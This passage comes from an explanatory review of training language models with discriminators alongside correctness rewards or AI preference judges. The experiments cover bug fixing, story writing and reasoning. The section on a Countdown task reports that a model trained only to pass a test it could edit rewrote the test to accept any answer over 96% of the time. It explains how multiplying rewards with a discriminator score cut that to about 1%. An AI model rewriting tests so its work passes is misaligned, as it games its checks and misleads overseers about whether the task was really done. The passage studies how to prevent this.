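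Training on the discriminator without the tests also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues conclude that the size of an edit is easy to learn from examples, whereas correctness is only implicit in them. RARO's discriminator did teach correctness, but it wrote out its reasoning and was shown the expert's answer, while VARL's discriminator only scored one program at a time.

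The second task was writing stories in response to prompts from Reddit, with popular human stories as the reference text. A program can't check a story, so the researchers counted a generated story as correct if an AI judge preferred it to the human story for the same prompt. This reward is an AI preference label, although they call it verifiable. The experiment therefore combines a preference judge and a discriminator in one reward, so it is unusually relevant to premises 2 and 3.

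A different and stronger judge, GPT-5.5, graded the finished models. VARL raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference judge alone gave a marginally higher win rate but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, while almost none of the human ones were. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix of tones, genres and structures. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to the human ones but improved the win rate only slightly.

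The preference judge thus accounted for most of the gain in quality, and the discriminator limited the narrowing that came with it. A KL penalty was a poor substitute for the discriminator. Even with the strongest penalty Damani and colleagues tried, a model trained on the preference judge alone stayed further from the human stories than VARL did, and it won less often than it did with a weaker penalty.

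### A test that the model could cheat

The third task was a version of Countdown in which the model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. The model is told to return the test unchanged, but it can cheat by rewriting the test to accept any solution. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and 10% of them cheated. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on these demonstrations.

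When Damani and colleagues then trained the model to pass the test, it cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. They suggest that a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens in an honest one and so incur little penalty. With VARL, the model cheated about 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%. That was almost as good as training with a test the model couldn't change.

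Multiplying the two rewards mattered here. Suppose that honest attempts pass 20% of the time and the discriminator scores them 0.5, while cheating always passes but scores 0.05:

| Strategy | Average reward if the two are added | Average reward if they are multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Rewriting the test | 1.00 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

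Multiplying the rewards favours honest work over cheating, while adding them does the reverse. In the experiments, adding them substantially worsened performance on this task but hardly affected bug fixing, where the two rewards rarely conflicted.

Damani and colleagues say that multiplication makes correctness the primary objective. This holds for a single output, because a wrong one gets no reward, but a generator can still get a higher average reward by being correct less often. One that passes 60% of the time with outputs scoring 0.5 averages 0.30, while one that passes 90% of the time with outputs scoring 0.2 averages 0.18.

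The scale of the discriminator's score matters as well. Earlier sections used log(D / (1 − D)), the score before it becomes a probability. With that score, a correct output with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than the 0 for a wrong one, and the generator would learn to produce wrong outputs. The probability D is never below 0, so using it as the score ensures that a correct output can't earn less than a wrong one.

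About 30 steps into VARL's training, cheating became more common and then quickly almost disappeared. The formula for the best possible discriminator suggests why. Cheating makes up 10% of the demonstrations, so a discriminator that keeps retraining would give these scores:

| Share of the generator's passing outputs that cheat | Score for cheating | Score for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
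| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

The more often the generator cheats, the less each instance earns. The same mechanism helps to explain why VARL's stories stayed varied.

The table also shows how much the method depends on the demonstrations. A perfect discriminator would not penalize a generator that cheats 10% of the time, as o4-mini did, so the formula alone doesn't explain a rate as low as 1%. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the discriminator would have rewarded it. Damani and colleagues caution that their method won't always prevent reward hacking, and say that it helps when the demonstrations show good behavior.

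### Scoring the steps of an argument

Discriminators have also helped models that had already been trained extensively in reasoning. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, started from two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They cut each solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and a discriminator marked each slice as sound or unsound. The generator's reward was the share of sound slices plus a point for a correct final answer. It could therefore learn which attempt had the largest share of sound slices, even if all its answers to a problem were wrong.

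Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It is unclear how much of this gain came from distinguishing reference text from generated text, because the discriminator had first learned from o4-mini's judgements of which slices were sound, and during training it was also rewarded when its scores matched whether the final answer was correct.

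Adversarial training can also improve the judge instead of the writer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to introduce errors into correct solutions so that a judge would learn to find increasingly subtle errors.

### What the discriminator reads

When Damani and colleagues let their discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length. The generator changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and story length swung back and forth while the quality reward stayed low.

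They solved this by having a Gemini model describe each story and giving the discriminator only the description. Training became more stable and rewards rose. But the descriptions covered plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the researchers also asked Gemini to assess how well structured and how clichéd each story was. The discriminator's standard for good writing may therefore have come partly from Gemini's opinions and the researchers' choice of headings.

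VARL also needed several precautions against instability. The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps. After that, it trained on a mixture of recent and older outputs, all of which had passed the check, so that it couldn't succeed just by spotting wrong answers. Whenever it identified more than 80% of the latest outputs correctly, the researchers paused its training to let the generator catch up. They report that these precautions reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

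### The distance left to the reference text

These experiments contradict premise 2 as stated. Every generator wrote fluently before it was trained with a discriminator, and most improved more than they could have by imitating the same examples. But the evidence is weaker for human reference text than for machine text. GPT-5-Chat wrote the reference answers for GAD, GPT-5 wrote those for RARO's Countdown task, and o4-mini wrote those for the test that could be cheated. People wrote the poems, bug fixes and stories, but AI judges graded the poems and stories. People judged the results of only one of the three methods, GAD, and its discriminator was never given human text. TextGAIL used both human reference text and human readers in 2021, but its generator was GPT-2.

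All the generators were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most started out writing far worse than the reference text. GPT-5 preferred the untrained model's poem to the original only 1.2% of the time, and the story writer began with a win rate of 2%. Such a large gap left plenty of room for training with a discriminator to improve them.

That gap can remain even when a model writes perfectly coherent stories, which can still lose to a human writer's 98% of the time. A model can also write better than the reference text, as OpenAI's summarisers did in 2020, and training it to match that text would then make its output worse. For the most capable models, then, a discriminator is useful only where developers can still find examples better than the model's own writing, or where they want some other property of the examples, such as their variety or the small size of a programmer's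 edits.
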